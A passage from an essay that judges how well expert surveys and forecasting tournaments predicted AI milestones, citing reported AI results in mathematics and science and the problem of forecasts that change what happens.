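Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the researchers in 2022 expected AI to do each task and whether AI had done it. They expected AI to beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds before it did any of the other tasks, but it still hadn't when Alexander wrote.

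Counting pairs gives a somewhat more favorable result. Alexander's tables consistently list nine of the 32 milestones as reached by AI and 21 as not reached. The other two, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from video, appear as reached in one table and unreached in another. Pairing each of the nine with each of the 21 gives 189 pairs in which AI reached one milestone first.

| Survey | Tied dates | Right order | Wrong order | Right, leaving out ties |
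|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 39 | 107 | 43 | 71% |
| 2022 | 41 | 107 | 41 | 72% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, but a score of about 70 percent could still be luck because there are only nine achieved milestones, and each appears in 21 pairs. The 2022 researchers did no better than those of 2016, although AI had reached at least three of the nine milestones before the 2022 group answered.

Since then, the researchers' most confident judgement about order has come into doubt. In 2016 their median dates were 2021 for a robot that can fold laundry as well as a shop worker can, and 2066 for an AI that proves publishable theorems. In 2022 the dates were 2027 and 2037. The surveys of 2019 and 2023 also put laundry well before theorems, so four groups of experts in a row agreed on this order.

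In 2023, Grace and colleagues added a harder task, solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The researchers they surveyed thought 33 of the 39 tasks, including laundry, would more likely than not be feasible within ten years. The mathematics problem was one of the six exceptions.

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within three years. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports a dispute over whether OpenAI took up the method after hearing of a mathematician's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

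On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

AI has also reached the milestone for routinely proving publishable theorems. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) mentions OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI-generated results that month. That is 40 years before the median forecast from the 2016 survey and 11 years before the one from 2022.

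It is less clear whether the laundry milestone has been met. Companies have shown robots folding clothes since at least 2024, but a demonstration on chosen clothes doesn't establish that a robot is as fast and as good as a shop worker. If a judge accepts the demonstrations, the experts had the order right but misjudged the gap, which was about two years instead of 45. If not, they had the order backwards. Either way, a writer who used their dates would have filled in decades of events between household robots and great mathematics when there was no such gap.

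The experts may have gone wrong by judging tasks by how hard people find them. Very few people can prove a new theorem, while nearly anyone can fold a shirt. But an AI can practise on millions of proofs because a computer can check each one at once, whereas a robot has to learn folding by handling real cloth, which is slow and costly. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s, long before the surveys, that adult reasoning is often easier to reproduce in machines than a small child's physical skills.

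Other forecasters also expected too little of AI in mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts debated and forecast long-term dangers, along with some nearer events. According to the institute's follow-up report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

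The tournament also asked how well AI would do on three standard tests by mid-2025. Experts had given the results that AI achieved a probability of between 21 and 44 percent, and superforecasters between 7 and 20 percent. These few related questions don't show that the experts are better forecasters in general. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on these tests, even though participants had spent months exchanging arguments.

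In these records, experts' dates were too early for fusion, Moon bases and cancer treatments, and far too late for mathematical AI. A timeline writer therefore can't correct expert dates by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

### A prediction that both camps shared

Events have already tested a forecast in the joint essay that Asterisk published in November 2025. Its five forecasters disagreed widely about the long term, but all expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still "not be able to independently discover new science".

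Eleven months later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) described a counterexample. Computer scientists had long assumed that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, but an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method with no human input. If theoretical computer science counts as science, the forecast failed more than two years before its date.

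People contributed more to some of the other results. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in a remark Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A person and an AI made that discovery together, so it doesn't by itself contradict the essay.

A case from biology is less clear. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it essentially the same finding as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre also suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

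Some evidence also supports the essay. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reports that it gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent. AI has so far made its clearest independent discoveries in areas where a computer can check the answer.

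The five forecasters could reasonably reply that they meant an AI that chooses its own questions and runs its own experiments across many fields. But they didn't write that down, so the dispute depends on what "independently" and "science" mean. On the plain reading, all five were wrong. Their agreement had looked like strong evidence because they came from opposed camps, but they all assumed that AI would not make discoveries until it could do nearly everything else.

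### Forecasts that change what happens

Another difficulty, which Gordon and Helmer listed in 1964, is that a forecast can help cause or prevent what it describes. Either effect makes the outcome an unreliable test of the forecast's accuracy.

Japan's surveys may have helped bring about the developments they forecast. The government uses them to plan research, so a topic that experts call important and feasible may attract money and people. Some of the 70 percent could have come true partly for that reason. Measuring this effect would require comparing topics that gained funding after a survey with similar topics that didn't, and the published assessments contain no such comparison. The Moon landing is a simpler case, because the official deadline shaped both the panel's forecast and the engineers' work.

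Published AI timelines could have the same effect. According to the joint essay, major AI companies say they will automate AI research and build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. A company that believes its rivals will succeed by 2028 has a reason to hurry, and investors who believe the same have a reason to pay for more computers. The same timeline might instead frighten a government into slowing the work, which would make the date wrong even if the forecasters had judged the technology perfectly.

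The 1964 war forecasts show how hard it is to score such cases afterwards. The organisers reported an 80 to 85 percent chance of avoiding a third world war until 1984, and thought the right policies could raise it to 95 percent. No such war occurred, which is consistent with both figures. The outcome also doesn't show whether the danger was small all along or governments had acted on warnings like this one.
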